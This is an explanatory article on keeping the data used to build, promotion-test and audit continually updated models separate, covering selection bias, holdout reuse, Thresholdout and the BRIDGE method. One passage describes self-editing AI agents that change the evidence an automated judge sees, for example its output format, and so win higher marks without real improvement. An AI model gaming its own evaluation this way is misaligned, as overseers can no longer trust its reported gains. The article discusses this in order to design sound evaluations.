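# Separate data for fitting, promotion testing and audit in continually updated models

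## What it means for a model to grade its own promotion

A continually updated model is a machine-learning system that its makers keep changing after they put it into service. They retrain it on new data, adjust its settings or rewrite the software around it. Each change produces a new version that may or may not be better than the old one, so someone has to repeatedly decide whether to replace the version in service. That version is the *incumbent*, a proposed new version is a *candidate*, and the decision to replace the incumbent with a candidate is a *promotion*.

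To decide whether to promote a candidate model, a team runs it and the current version on cases with known answers and compares their scores. The comparison is informative about future cases only if the test cases played no part in making the candidate, which is why engineers have long held some data back from training. This condition is awkward to maintain for a model that keeps changing, because one flow of incoming data has to supply the material for both building and judging new versions. With repeated updates, the team tests a new candidate on the held-back data every month, and the people who built it remember how the last one did.

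### The update cycle

A hypothetical hospital network uses a model to flag urgent chest scans so that radiologists read those first. Each month its engineers build 20 candidate versions and the network makes one promotion decision, which comes to 240 candidates and 12 decisions a year. Radiologists have labelled 1,000 test scans as urgent or not urgent, and a version's score is the share it classifies correctly.

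Each month, scans arrive from the network's wards with the radiologists' reports. The engineers fit 20 candidates to this data, varying the mix of training scans, the training settings, or the threshold above which a scan counts as urgent. They choose one and freeze it, so nobody may change it once anyone opens its test data. They then test it against the incumbent and replace the incumbent only if the candidate passes. Radiologists work with whichever model is in service for a month, and their work produces the next batch of data.

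Because of that last step, the incumbent helps shape the data for its successor. A radiologist opens a flagged scan early and looks for a problem, while an unflagged scan waits and may get a quicker read. The labels in next month's training data therefore depend in part on what this month's model flagged. In its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, asks makers of models that learn after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The draft describes a device's life as a loop, from planning through testing and use back to planning. It also notes that poor results in use need not lead to a new model, since changing the device's labelling or re-evaluating the existing model may be better.

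The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek advance approval for a plan of future changes. For each planned change, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for the manufacturer to describe how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and carry out the update. Updates may range from once a year or less to continuous change during use. Retraining may start on a schedule, when enough new data have accumulated, or when the data have drifted from those used to train the model.

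The cycle can run without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies it to software agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows, where the version being tested is the whole configuration. The paper also adds a canary stage between the test and full service, in which the candidate handles a limited share of the work while being monitored. The candidate must stay frozen during this stage too, because otherwise the monitored system is no longer the one that passed the test.

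Lonkar tried the scheme only in simulation, so the preprint is worth more for its definitions than for its evidence. It writes the making of candidate number $j$ as

$$\widetilde{A}_j = \mathcal{U}(I_j, \mathcal{E}_j),$$

where $I_j$ is the incumbent, $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the experience on hand (past scans, scores, error lists, complaints), and $\mathcal{U}$ is whatever turns the two into a new version, be it a training run, a search program or a roomful of engineers. What the hospital network wants to know is, in simplified form,

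$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[D_j(Z) \mid \mathcal{H}_j\right].$$

$D_j(Z)$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on a scan $Z$, and $\mathcal{H}_j$ is everything known just before the team freezes the candidate and draws its test sample. So $\Delta_j$ is the average gain on the kind of scans the network will be used on. If the team draws its test scans from that population after the freeze, the average gain on the sample is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_j$. Scans collected earlier and kept sealed also work, provided nothing about them reached $\mathcal{E}_j$. Once $\mathcal{E}_j$ includes the test scans or results on them, the candidate depends partly on those scans. Its average gain on them then still measures the improvement on those thousand scans, but may be a poor guide to the improvement on the next thousand patients.

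### Three streams, defined by who may learn from them

The usual way to meet this condition is to divide the data. The purpose of the division is to control what people and programs may learn from each part. Splitting the data by date or file name is easy but does not do this.

The *adaptation stream* is all the data used to fit, tune or choose candidates, and so to decide what to build. The people and programs that build the model may learn from it any number of times, including the training program, an automated search over settings, and an engineer looking for patterns in last week's errors.

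The *validation stream* is used to decide whether one frozen candidate should replace the incumbent, and it must not influence the design of candidates. In the hospital network, the 1,000 test scans are meant to be used this way, so the engineers do not see the scans, their labels, or a list of the ones the candidate missed.

Builders and promotion testers must keep away from the *audit stream*. It is for the people who investigate failures in service and check whether the process as a whole can be trusted. Suppose that every monthly candidate for a year passes its promotion test with a gain of half a percentage point. On paper, the December model is six points better than the one it started from. If the monthly tests were sound, scans that nobody has used for building or promotion should show about the same gain. If they show a gain of only one point, something in the process has been producing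 false gains. The twelve passed tests can't be used as evidence against this, because their soundness is in question.

Whether data can still serve as a test set therefore depends on how their results have been used, not only on where they are stored. Suppose the network keeps its thousand scans in a folder called "test", and the January candidate misses several cases of collapsed lung. An engineer reads the list of misses and adds more collapsed lungs to the training data for February. Nobody has copied a test scan into the training data, and the folder is unchanged, but the February candidate was shaped partly by those scans and will probably do better on them than on other patients' scans. This is called *leakage*, which means any path by which information about test cases reaches the fitting or the choice of a candidate. Test data are called *spent* once their results have influenced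 a candidate.

Whether test data are fresh depends on the candidate being tested. The January score is still valid because the January candidate was complete before anyone saw its misses, but the team cannot trust the February score. Lonkar likewise holds that a result that has helped to modify a candidate is no longer fresh for the modified candidate, which needs either a new sample or a statistical method that allows for the reuse. Calling the data a test set does not satisfy this rule, and Lonkar also asks for control over how results flow back into design.

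A small team doesn't need to staff three departments. Lonkar assigns proposing changes, measuring them and setting acceptable risk to distinct roles, which need not be separate teams, but asks that the roles remain distinguishable in logs and incident reviews. Supplying enough labels is harder for a small team. If each of the 12 yearly decisions used a fresh thousand scans, radiologists would have to label 12,000 a year for promotion tests, plus more for audit.

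### A clash of vocabularies

The word "validation" has two nearly opposite meanings. Machine-learning papers commonly divide data into training, validation and test sets, and researchers use the validation set for tuning, comparing versions of a model on it and keeping the best. In medical-device regulation, validation means objective evidence that a finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A reported score of "94% on validation data" may therefore have helped to pick the model, and it is evidence for a promotion only if it comes from cases that had no influence on the model.

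IMDRF repeats its 2022 advice that people developing devices should avoid the word "validation" for training and tuning, or at least say which sense they mean. FDA speaks of training, tuning and test data and does not use "validation" for tuning. By its definitions, developers use training data to build the model and tuning data to evaluate a small number of trained models, for instance with different architectures or hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training). FDA counts this evaluation as part of the training process. Developers then use test data to estimate performance. These data should be independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from other sites. The definitions are from the December 2024 edition of the guidance; a newer edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), followed in August 2025.

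Lonkar divides evidence into development, validation and audit partitions, but the names of the last two don't match the streams they correspond to. The validation partition is used to compare designs, as is usual in machine learning, so it belongs to the adaptation stream. The audit partition is used to decide whether to promote the frozen candidate, so it corresponds to the validation stream.

| What the data do | Stream | Many machine-learning papers | FDA | Lonkar |
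|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit candidates | Adaptation | training data | training data | development partition |
| Compare candidates and choose one | Adaptation | validation data | tuning data | validation partition |
| Decide whether one frozen candidate is promoted | Validation | test data | test data | audit partition |
| Check the whole process and review incidents | Audit | no settled name | none defined | none defined |

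The gaps in the bottom row matter more than the mismatched names because people who have only three labels naturally assume that the test set is for both making the monthly decisions and checking them. Each decision gives the builders a little information, even if they learn only that the candidate failed, so after a year of decisions the test set is a poor check on whether those decisions were sound.

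### Four routes to self-grading

A model grades its own promotion when the evidence for promoting it depends on the information, or on the judgement, that produced it. The phrase is a figure of speech. It implies no intention in the model and no dishonesty in the team, and most cases probably come about because somebody found a convenient file. There are four routes:

1. The candidate's training data include the test cases or near copies of them, such as a second scan of the same patient from the following day.
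2. The test scores choose the winner, as when the team runs all 20 candidates on the 1,000 scans, promotes the best and reports its score on those scans as its accuracy (the excess in that score is selection bias).
3. Earlier results on the test cases guide the design, as with the engineer and the collapsed lungs (testing again on the same scans is then adaptive reuse).
4. The labels or the scoring come from the model or from the signal that trained it, as when the incumbent's own flags go into the records as the correct answers.

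A self-graded candidate may well be better than the incumbent, but its score is a less reliable way to tell, and how much less depends on the overlap between the test and training data. If two of the thousand test scans have near copies in the training data, they can move the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. If 100 of them do, and the candidate gets all 100 right where it would otherwise have got 90, its score rises by a full percentage point with no benefit to any new patient. That is twice the monthly gain of half a point in the earlier example, so a candidate slightly worse than the incumbent could pass as a clear improvement.

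New scans solve part of this problem. A thousand independent scans that arrive after the freeze cannot have been used to train the model, pick the winner or guide the design. But they do not correct a faulty scorer. If the people or programs that label the new scans are influenced by the model's flags, the new labels will have the same bias, and a larger sample will only measure the biased score more precisely. Lonkar describes a more extreme case with agents that edit themselves, where a candidate may alter the mechanism that produces the evidence, such as the format of the output that an evaluator sees. An automated judge biased towards the new format will then give higher marks to work that is no better. When one agent proposes a change, evaluates it and endorses it on overlapping evidence, Lonkar calls the result a self-confirming loop. To break it, the team needs a judgement from outside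 the loop as well as cases from outside the training data.

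## Why the data that chose a candidate cannot also test it

In January the hospital network's engineers have 20 candidates. Suppose they run all 20 on the 1,000 test scans and promote the one with the highest score, 91.8%. Although none of the candidates trained on those scans and nobody had looked at them before, the score probably overestimates how well the promoted candidate will do on new patients, because the engineers chose it for having the highest score.

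### Why the winner's score is too high

Let $\theta_k$ be candidate $k$'s true accuracy, the share it would get right of all the scans the network might send it, and let $X_k$ be its score on the thousand test scans.

1. Each score is true accuracy plus sampling error: $X_k = \theta_k + \varepsilon_k$. The error is positive when the thousand scans happen to suit the candidate and negative when they don't. Over many possible samples it averages zero.
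2. The team picks the candidate with the highest $X_k$. A candidate can get there by being accurate, by being lucky, or both, so the choice favours positive errors.
3. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, although each candidate's score was unbiased before the choice.

In symbols, with $k^*$ for the winner,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{k^*}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k X_k\Big] \;\ge\; \max_k \theta_k \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\theta_{k^*}].$$

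The first inequality holds because the largest of several noisy numbers is, on average, at least as large as the largest of their averages. The second holds because the chosen candidate can't be better than the best one. The difference between the first and last quantities is the *selection bias*, which arises even when nobody cheats. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) makes the same point about ordinary tuning, where the error rate on held-out data is unbiased for any one model but optimistic for the model with the lowest error rate.

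The size of the bias is easiest to work out for $K$ equally good candidates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The winner then leads by luck alone, and its score is too high by $s\,m_K$ on average, where $m_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The usual approximation is

$$m_K \approx \sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The expression $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ overestimates the expected maximum for small $K$. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, gives a fuller formula that subtracts a correction, which shrinks slowly as $K$ grows. For 20 candidates, the correction lowers the estimate from $2.45s$ to $1.94s$, close to the exact $1.87s$. The simple expression is still useful because, according to the same paper, it is an upper bound on the expected maximum however the errors are correlated.

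A version that classifies 90% of scans correctly has a standard error, on 1,000 scans, of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 percentage points. The best of 20 such versions scores about $1.87 \times 0.95 \approx 1.8$ points too high. The January winner's 91.8% is what the network should expect from 20 candidates that are all exactly 90% accurate, and so no better than a 90% incumbent.

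| Equal, independent candidates | Exact $m_K$ | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ | Winner's excess on 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.4 points |

Most of the bias comes from the first few candidates, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.6 points. More scans reduce the bias slowly, since the network would need 4,000 scans to halve it.

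If one candidate is far better than the rest, luck rarely determines which one is chosen, so the bias is small. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the largest bias in small, noisy samples with near-ties, and little bias when one option was clearly ahead. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that, as test cases accumulate, the bias builds up early and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged. The bias is likely to be larger in monthly updates, because 20 variations on one model tend to perform similarly.

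### Candidates that resemble one another

Comparing closely related candidates does have an advantage, because their errors are not independent. The 20 candidates share most of their training data and fail on many of the same difficult scans. When they all run on the same test scans, an unusually hard sample lowers every score without favoring any candidate. Their ranking depends only on the scans on which they disagree.

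If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the bias shrinks to

$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K.$$

Two versions with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 18% of scans. Suppose the network's candidates disagree on only 4%, or 40 scans in the thousand. Then $1-\rho = 4/18$, and the winner's excess falls from 1.8 points to about 0.8. This is a good reason to compare candidates on the same scans, since giving each its own thousand would raise the excess back to 1.8 points.

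Comparing the winner with the incumbent on the same scans also makes the measured gain less noisy, but it doesn't remove the remaining 0.8 points of bias. The incumbent wasn't chosen for its score on these scans, so its error still averages zero and doesn't offset the winner's upward bias. If the incumbent also disagrees with each candidate on 4% of scans, the standard error of a measured gain is about 0.63 points, which is less than the bias. A one-sided test that passes a candidate with no real gain 5% of the time would pass the best of 20 such candidates about a third of the time. Making all the versions even more alike would not lower that rate, because the bias and the standard error would shrink in proportion.

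Teams can easily overestimate how alike their candidates are. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one small language model on two benchmarks. Pooled over all the questions, the versions' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90, but their ranking scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The ranking gave both benchmarks equal weight, so the smaller one contributed 91% of the sampling variance with only 8.6% of the questions, and the versions differed more on that benchmark. The correlation between ranking scores also depends on what counts as a fresh sample. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark rather than single questions.

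Yang and Chen also calculated how much similarity between versions reduces the necessary correction. In their illustrative settings, a provider that picks the best of 27 related versions must clear the same threshold as one that picks the best of 5 to 19 independent versions. They advise using the lowest correlation between any two versions rather than the average, because a family of near-copies with one outlier has a high average, yet the outlier is still an extra chance at a lucky score. A version that resembles the others can still be a real improvement. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of its day were very similar, but notes that two models that are 85% similar can still differ by as much as 15% in accuracy.

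### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from a study of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

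They could not see the private scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score was uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, so noise could easily explain the 17-point gap. A company that published only the higher score would still have moved up four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

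The simulations are weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues put the benefit of private testing at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these figures can't both describe the same setting. The simulated versions also differ in true skill, so part of the benefit comes from finding a better model. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their evidence establishes that private testing took place and can move a model up the ranking, but we can't tell from it how much of Llama 4's score was luck.

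They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for instance to three. A hospital network can do the equivalent by recording all 20 January scores, since a reader who sees only the winner's score can't tell how much to subtract from it. On some leaderboards, ordinary noise is the larger problem. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model beats the next one down on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed benchmarks. They found that 391 of the claims lacked statistical support, even before any allowance for private testing.

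### Ranking candidates and measuring the winner

It still makes sense to choose by score, because the highest-scoring candidate is the best guess even if all 20 scores are too noisy to separate the candidates. According to *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015), selection can be perfect even with biased scores, as long as a higher score goes with higher true performance. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, distinguish between overstating the chosen model's score and losing performance by choosing a model worse than the best one available. In their simulation of regression models fitted to 100 data points, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates while the performance loss stayed negligible.

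After choosing the best of the 20 candidates, the network also has to decide whether it beats the incumbent. Even the ranking of these two models is unreliable, because it compares the best of 20 scores with a single score. The 2018 paper on validation error gives a similar example, in which the best model from method A has an error rate of 0.10 on the held-out data and the best from method B has 0.06. Method B may still be worse, for instance if the team tried far more settings of it.

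The network can therefore use the thousand scans to pick the January winner, but those scans then belong to the adaptation stream, and it needs others to decide on promotion. A fresh test measures the winner's gain but does not fix a bad choice. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) makes this point about a second layer of cross-validation, which can give an unbiased estimate for the selected model even if that model is poor. If the winner fails and the engineers try the runner-up on the same fresh scans, they are now using those scans to choose a candidate as well.

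### BRIDGE

Setting aside a second sample uses up labels, and *cross-fitting* can reduce some of that loss. It splits the data into parts and uses each in turn for choosing and testing, but never uses the same part to do both for one candidate. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) bases a rule for accepting model updates on cross-fitting and tests it on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, as well as synthetic ones.

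In the standard set-up, the procedure starts with 2,430 labelled rows of tabular data. It fits its base models on 630 of them and divides the remaining 1,800 into three folds of 600. The incumbent is a standard tree-based classifier. The 173 candidates are either the same classifier with different decision thresholds or mixtures of it with two other kinds of model.

1. It picks the best candidate on two of the folds and compares that candidate with the incumbent on the third. It does this three times, so that each fold serves once as the test.
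2. It pools the results of the three comparisons and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain could vary by chance. This is a bootstrap.
3. It accepts the update only if the gain's 5% quantile, the value that 5% of the resampled gains fall below, is more than 0.005, or half a percentage point.
4. If it accepts, it picks again using all 1,800 rows and deploys the result.

Sunaryono first set aside a *locked reference* for each dataset to test whether accepted updates were real improvements. The acceptance rule never used it. An accepted update counted as a false improvement unless it beat the incumbent on the locked reference. Ties counted as false improvements because replacing a model uses resources and carries risk.

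The simplest method in the comparison was a naive rule that accepted the best candidate whenever it beat the incumbent on the data used to choose it. Two others were plain holdouts, which used one part of the 1,800 rows to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. A corrected t-test with re-selection repeated the choice within each of ten random splits. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were false improvements and the number of updates accepted per 100 decisions.

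| Rule | False, 11 new datasets | Accepted per 100 | False, 12 clinical tasks | Accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 19.1% | 97 | 20.0% | 94 |
| Holdout, two-thirds choose and one-third tests | 1.3% | 13.9 | 0.0% | 41.1 |
| Holdout, half and half | 3.2% | 17.3 | 0.0% | 46.0 |
| Corrected t-test with re-selection | 2.3% | 31.7 | 0.4% | 58.4 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 25.8 | 0.0% | 50.0 |

Every rule that separated choosing from testing did far better than the naive rule. BRIDGE accepted more updates than the holdouts at a similar rate of false improvements. The t-test accepted even more, and its error rate on the new datasets was not significantly different from BRIDGE's. Tests that treated the winner as the only candidate did worse, with 6.3% to 12.0% false improvements on the new datasets when run on the data used to choose it.

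The clinical tasks used existing records from mammograms, an HIV trial, two American health surveys, Mexican Covid-19 cases and intensive-care admissions. Each of the 12 tasks had 200 trials. The main measure was net benefit, weighted so that one true positive offset four false positives. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement on the locked reference.

This result is less secure than it looks. All 453 of the naive rule's false improvements came from the two health surveys, which supplied eight of the 12 tasks. The difference between the rules is significant across the tasks but not across the six data sources ($p = 0.17$), and tasks from the same survey share respondents. This was also a second attempt on the same tasks, after an earlier clinical run with a different measure failed its own criterion. The result also depends heavily on the measure. On balanced accuracy,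 which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, the naive rule had 0.3% false improvements and BRIDGE had 0.4%, so there was almost nothing to reduce.

The incumbent was also easy to beat on net benefit because it used the default decision threshold of 0.5 rather than one suited to the clinical aim. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding 91 true positives and 197 false positives. This is a gain if one true positive is worth four false positives, but a clinic with few staff for follow-up tests might weigh them differently. BRIDGE is a single-author preprint, and nobody has tested the rule prospectively in a clinic.

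Cross-fitting explains less of the improvement than one might expect. On the 11 new datasets, the bootstrap bound and the minimum gain without cross-fitting reduced false improvements to 2.7%, and the difference from BRIDGE's 1.1% could be due to chance. The selection bias was small to begin with, as the naive estimate of the gain was too high by an average of 0.0034, or about a third of a point. Choosing the best of 173 independent, equally good candidates with 90% accuracy on 1,800 rows would produce a bias of roughly 1.9 points, but most of BRIDGE's candidates were closely related. The benefit of cross-fitting was clearer in a larger search. When Sunaryono refined the candidate grid from 173 settings to 11,249 on another 11 datasets, false improvements rose from 3.4% to 9.2% without cross-fitting and from 1.2% to 3.4% with it.

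### When cross-fitting can replace a separate set

Cross-fitting works only if the team can repeat the whole choice inside each round. A program that picks the best of 173 settings can run three times on different folds, with nothing carried over between runs. But an engineer who studied all 1,800 rows before proposing those settings can't start fresh for each fold, so what they learned influences every round. If the candidate models were trained on the folds, the team would also have to retrain them for each round. BRIDGE avoids this by fitting its base models on separate rows and using the folds only to choose among finished models. The rule itself takes about 0.03 seconds to run.

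The folds must also be independent. Two scans of one patient belong in the same fold, or the network will choose a candidate using one scan and test it on the other. Because all the folds come from the same past data, cross-fitting can't show whether a candidate will still work after the patients or the scanners change. BRIDGE does not address such changes.

Even when these conditions hold, the result measures the selection procedure more directly than the deployed model. The three rounds may pick three different candidates, and the final selection on all the data may pick a fourth. This did little harm in BRIDGE. The cross-fitted estimate was too low by 0.0034 on average, probably because each round used only two-thirds of the rows for selection. The deployed version's gain on the locked reference was at least as large as the test's lower bound in 80% to 96% of cases. A hospital network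 could reasonably use cross-fitting for routine changes from a fixed menu, such as monthly threshold adjustments. To test a new model that engineers have shaped by hand, the network needs fresh scans and one frozen candidate.

The evidence also covers only single decisions on tabular data. Sunaryono leaves repeated updates of the same model to future work. Repeated updates add another problem because the results of one round can influence the candidates in the next.

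### The cost in labels

One objection to holding data back is that it wastes labels, a serious problem when each label takes a radiologist's time. BRIDGE's results partly support this objection. On the new datasets, the plain holdouts accepted 14 to 17 updates per 100 decisions, while the naive rule accepted 97, most of which were real improvements. BRIDGE accepted about a quarter as many updates as the naive rule, with 2.5 times the average gain per update, so its total gain was about two-thirds as large. A team that could swap models for free and did not need to know how good they were would have done better by always deploying the top-scoring candidate.

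In a hospital network, by contrast, radiologists have to get used to each new version, and the network has to tell doctors and regulators how accurate that version is. It is worth missing some small improvements to avoid useless replacements, though how many depends on how much harm each does. Engineers can also improve a rejected candidate and propose it again when more scans have arrived.

Statistical corrections can let a team keep all its labels in one pool. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents one that gives valid uncertainty ranges for the winner whatever the dependence between candidates, and that adapts to the amount of selection bias. McLatchie and Vehtari's correction needs less computation and estimates how much luck to expect in the winning score from the number of candidates and the spread of their scores. Such methods need an accurate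 record of every candidate the team tried. They may be unnecessary when one candidate is far ahead, since *Valuing Winners* found that the uncorrected score was often more accurate in that case.

Labels from a promotion test can still be used for training, since the test scans can join the adaptation stream after the decision. The test may also need far fewer labels than scans. Sunaryono mentions an existing method that requests labels only for cases on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. When both versions give a scan the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the scan adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 4% of a thousand fresh scans, radiologists need to label only 40. Over 12 monthly decisions, that comes to about 480 labels instead of 12,000. However, the network would learn only which version is more accurate and by how much, and would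 need other labels to measure either version's accuracy.

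## How repeated test results wear out a held-out set

Suppose the hospital network freezes its January winner, tests it alone on a thousand fresh scans, and tells the engineers only that it failed. In February the engineers have a new candidate, and the network wants to test it on the same scans rather than ask the radiologists to label more. The engineers haven't seen the scans or a list of errors, but the February result would still be slightly less trustworthy than the January one, because they built the new candidate knowing that the previous one had failed.

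### What a pass or a fail gives away

Suppose the January candidate gave extra weight to scans from portable machines. If it fails the test, the engineers will probably drop that change and try something else, and if it passes, they will keep the change and build on it. Either way, the February candidate depends on how the January candidate did on the thousand test scans.

A candidate with no real improvement can pass because the sample happens to suit it. Its successors share most of its behaviour, so they will tend to score well on the same scans for the same reason.

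Choosing among 20 finished candidates is easier to correct for than adaptive reuse, because the team can list them all before it opens the test data. In adaptive reuse, the first result affects which candidates the engineers build next, so the team can't list them all in advance. The network can't prevent this by withholding the result, because a candidate that passes goes into service, where everyone can see it.

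### A classifier made of coincidences

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how far reuse can mislead when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a held-out set. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new cases of this kind. A simulated analyst then followed a common recipe:

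1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, on the training set and again on the held-out set.
2. Keep an attribute only if both correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard deviation of what chance would produce.
3. Take the attributes with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on each case.
4. Measure the accuracy of the vote on the held-out set.

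With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, averaged over 100 repetitions. Its true accuracy was 50%.

The 63% accuracy comes from selecting attributes that match the held-out labels by chance. About 5% of the 10,000 random attributes, or about 500, pass the check in step 2. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is too weak to be useful alone and disappears on new cases. But when all 500 vote, they shift the total toward the right answer by about a third of its standard deviation, which is enough to be right on 63% of the held-out cases.

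This analyst was careful by ordinary standards, using only attributes confirmed on the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result. But the analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the held-out set. The hospital's engineers get only 12 answers a year from theirs, so they should expect much less distortion.

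### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst submits questions whose answers are averages over cases, such as a candidate's accuracy. The program returns a number without ever showing the held-out data. Its operator first sets a threshold, an amount of random noise, and a limit on how many times the program may release a held-out result.

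1. The program adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't tell exactly where it lies.
2. For each question, it calculates the average on the training set and the average on the held-out set.
3. It adds fresh noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two averages is larger.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
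5. If the gap is larger, the training average was misleading. The program returns the held-out average with some noise added, takes one off the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the replies *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one held-out scan would hardly change the probabilities of the possible replies. Because an analyst can barely detect the effect of a single scan, they can't tailor a candidate to the quirks of a particular thousand scans.

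In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. In a second version, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The theorem allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them expose overfitting, but it can require a very large set. Suppose the hospital network wants 12 answers, all accurate to within 3.9 percentage points, with a 5% chance of any larger error. With a budget of one, the theorem requires about seven million scans. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The experiment's success suggests that the method can work on 10,000 cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee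 this.

Thresholdout also helps little when a model has memorised its training data. A classifier that gets nearly every training scan right will show a large gap between its training and held-out scores each time, and each test will use up some of the budget. The theorem allows other estimates in place of the training average, so the network could use the candidate's score on its tuning scans instead.

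### Counting the candidates that might have been built

A simpler approach is to release only a pass or a fail, and to make the test strict enough to allow for what those answers reveal. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. For one candidate, fixed before anyone opens the test data, with score $X$ on $n$ scans and true accuracy $\theta$,

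$$\Pr(X - \theta > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the network tests on 1,000 scans and accepts at most a 5% chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by more than the margin $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon$ is 3.9 points.

Now suppose the network fixes 12 candidates in advance and wants at most a 5% chance that any of their scores is too high by more than the margin. It can allow each candidate a twelfth of the 5%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This raises the margin to 5.2 points.

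If the engineers design each candidate after seeing the last result, the network has to count every candidate that they might have built. There is one possible candidate in January. There are two in February, one for each January result, and four in March. By December there are 2,048, and the year's total is $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$. The engineers will build only 12 of these, but the test scans affect only which path they take through the tree. They do not affect what lies at each branch. Each possible candidate is therefore independent of the scans, and the network can share the 5% among all 4,095. With $M$ possible candidates and a total error chance of $\delta$, the margin is

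$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which comes to 7.5 points for the network.

| Tests in a year | Possible candidates | Margin on 1,000 scans | Scans needed for a 3.9-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 | 3.9 points | 1,000 |
| 12 fixed in advance, same scans | 12 | 5.2 points | 1,800 |
| 12 chosen after each pass or fail, same scans | 4,095 | 7.5 points | 3,800 |
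| 12 chosen after each pass or fail, fresh scans every time | 12 | 5.2 points | 22,000 in total |

Reusing a held-out set requires far fewer labelled scans than it first appears. The number of possible candidates doubles every month, but the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. The network can restore the 3.9-point margin with one set of about 3,800 scans used all year, whereas labelling a fresh set for each update would take about 22,000.

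This saving depends on three assumptions. The scans must be independent, so several scans of one patient can't count as separate evidence. The population must also stay the same, because January's scans may poorly represent December's patients if the network has since bought new scanners or opened a children's ward. Finally, the engineers must learn nothing about the test scans except whether each candidate passed. If the network released the exact number of correct answers each month, every result would have 1,001 possible values instead of two, and the margin would rise to about 20 points. Releasing a list of the scans each candidate missed would leave no useful guarantee.

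These margins are worst-case limits, so typical errors will be smaller. They also apply to a candidate's accuracy, while promotion depends on its gain over the incumbent. If the two versions disagree on 4% of scans, the margins for the gain are roughly 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points under a normal approximation, instead of 3.9, 5.2 and 7.5. A real improvement of half a point would be hard to confirm on a thousand scans even in the first month, and reusing the scans makes it harder.

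### ease.ml/ci

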